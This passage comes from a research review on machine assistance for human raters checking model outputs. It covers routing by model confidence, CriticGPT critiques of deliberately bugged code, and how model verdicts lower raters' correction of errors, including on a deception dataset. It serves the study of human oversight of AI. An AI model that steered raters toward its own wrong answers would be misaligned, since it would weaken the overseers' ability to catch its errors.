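Overall accuracy hardly changed, but raters corrected far fewer of the models' errors. Their accuracy on unsafe agent plans also fell, from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet's help and to 84.9% with Gemini's. Shi and colleagues caution that these are observational comparisons, so differences between the groups may explain part of the drop. Shi and colleagues didn't test showing raters the evidence without an answer, which had worked best in the DeepMind study.

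Letting raters choose from several answers did little to protect them from a wrong one in the deception dataset. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong and another on the list was right, raters picked the right one only 11% of the time. They couldn't see which answer Sonnet preferred, so they probably found its reasons for that answer more convincing.

Routing didn't work well either. The researchers tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and forms of help. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points lower than that of the raters alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

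The models' confidence was probably too poor a guide to which answers were right. A randomly chosen right answer had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 73% of the time for Sonnet and 68% for Gemini, where guessing would give 50%. An evaluator should therefore test routing on their own material before using it to choose which claims people see.

The evidence on machine assistance with long answers is more limited. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which people checked long answers from GPT-4 through online research. Half of them also received guidance from GPT-4 on how to research its claims. The guidance gave them no overall advantage. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

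In the same paper's other study, 192 people discussed difficult questions with GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time. Some of them first read its arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when GPT-4 was wrong but didn't help overall. Explanations for both answers had a similar effect in Si's experiment.

### Critiques that list possible faults

A model can also point out possible faults and leave the verdict to the rater. The best-known early example is CriticGPT, which McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) describe in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. OpenAI trained it to comment on code and attach each comment to a quotation from the code.

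To get code with known errors, the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and describe each one. CriticGPT, other models and people then reviewed the code, and contractors rated the reviews without knowing who had written them. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review, but CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs.

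It also invented more problems than the human reviewers did, and raised more trivial ones. Longer critiques listed more real bugs but also more false ones, so the researchers built a setting that controls their length. They didn't determine the best balance between catching real bugs and avoiding false ones.

Some contractors started with CriticGPT's comments filled in, and could delete, edit or add to them. Their reviews covered more of the serious problems than reviews by people working alone, and contained fewer invented or trivial problems than CriticGPT's own reviews. But they contained more invented or trivial problems than the unassisted reviews, so the contractors didn't remove all the false comments.

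McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, they showed the critique to another contractor, who agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When contractors rechecked "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time.

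Critiques can reveal errors that a first reader missed, but the gap between 24% and 6% probably overstates how much they help. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had already flagged as suspicious, and the second contractor didn't confirm a serious problem in the other 76%. Some contractors may also have accepted a criticism because it sounded convincing.

The code in these tests was short, and a bug in a program is often easier to confirm than a gap in an argument because the rater can run the code. Raters have no such test for a claim that a guideline omits an important group of patients. Critiques of justifications should therefore point to a place where the rater can check them. For example, "Source E gives no dose for a 20 kg child" is more useful than "The evidence for the dose seems weak" because the rater can open Source E and look.

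Critiques can also influence ratings. In a small feasibility study in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a conference paper with the help of the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are too few to establish an effect, but raters who read the same critique may agree because of it.

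### Which help fits which step

The results suggest giving raters different help at different points in the two-pass procedure for checking claims.

| Help from a model | When the rater sees it | What the rater still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Sources and relevant passages | Before labelling the claim | Read around each passage, and search the source again if the model found nothing |
| A list of possible faults | After the first labels, before the final ones | Check each fault against the source or transcript, and look for others |
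| A verdict, with or without reasons | After the final labels | Keep or change the label, and record why |

The best-supported use of a model is to find sources and passages for raters. This helped inexperienced raters in the DeepMind study and didn't harm experienced ones. It may not save time, since the DeepMind raters took longer with every form of help than without it. A model can also miss a passage or select only passages that favour the claim, so the evaluator should ask it for passages that conflict with the claim as well as those that support it. For decisive claims, the rater should search the source before seeing the model's selection.

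A list of faults is most useful for problems that raters tend to overlook, such as missing evidence and lost qualifiers. Raters see the list after recording their first labels, because those who start with it may check only what is on it. The evaluator should count how many of the listed faults are real. If most are false, raters will waste time on them and may start to dismiss the real ones.

A model's verdict is best used only for routing claims and finding disagreements. If the model labels a claim "no support" and the rater has recorded "full support", a third person can read the passage without seeing either label. This way, the evaluator can find claims to recheck without the model's label influencing the rater's.

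Before adopting any form of machine assistance, an evaluator should test it on claims with known answers and report raters' accuracy separately for the claims the model gets right and those it gets wrong. Suppose a model is right about 80 of 100 claims. Without help, raters are right on 70% of those 80 and 60% of the other 20, for a total of 68 correct labels. With the model's verdicts, they are right on 85% and 40%, for a total of 76. The total rises, but the raters now correct only 8 of the model's 20 errors instead of 12, and the model alone would have scored 80. The evaluator should repeat the test as the raters gain experience, and keep a group working without help for comparison.
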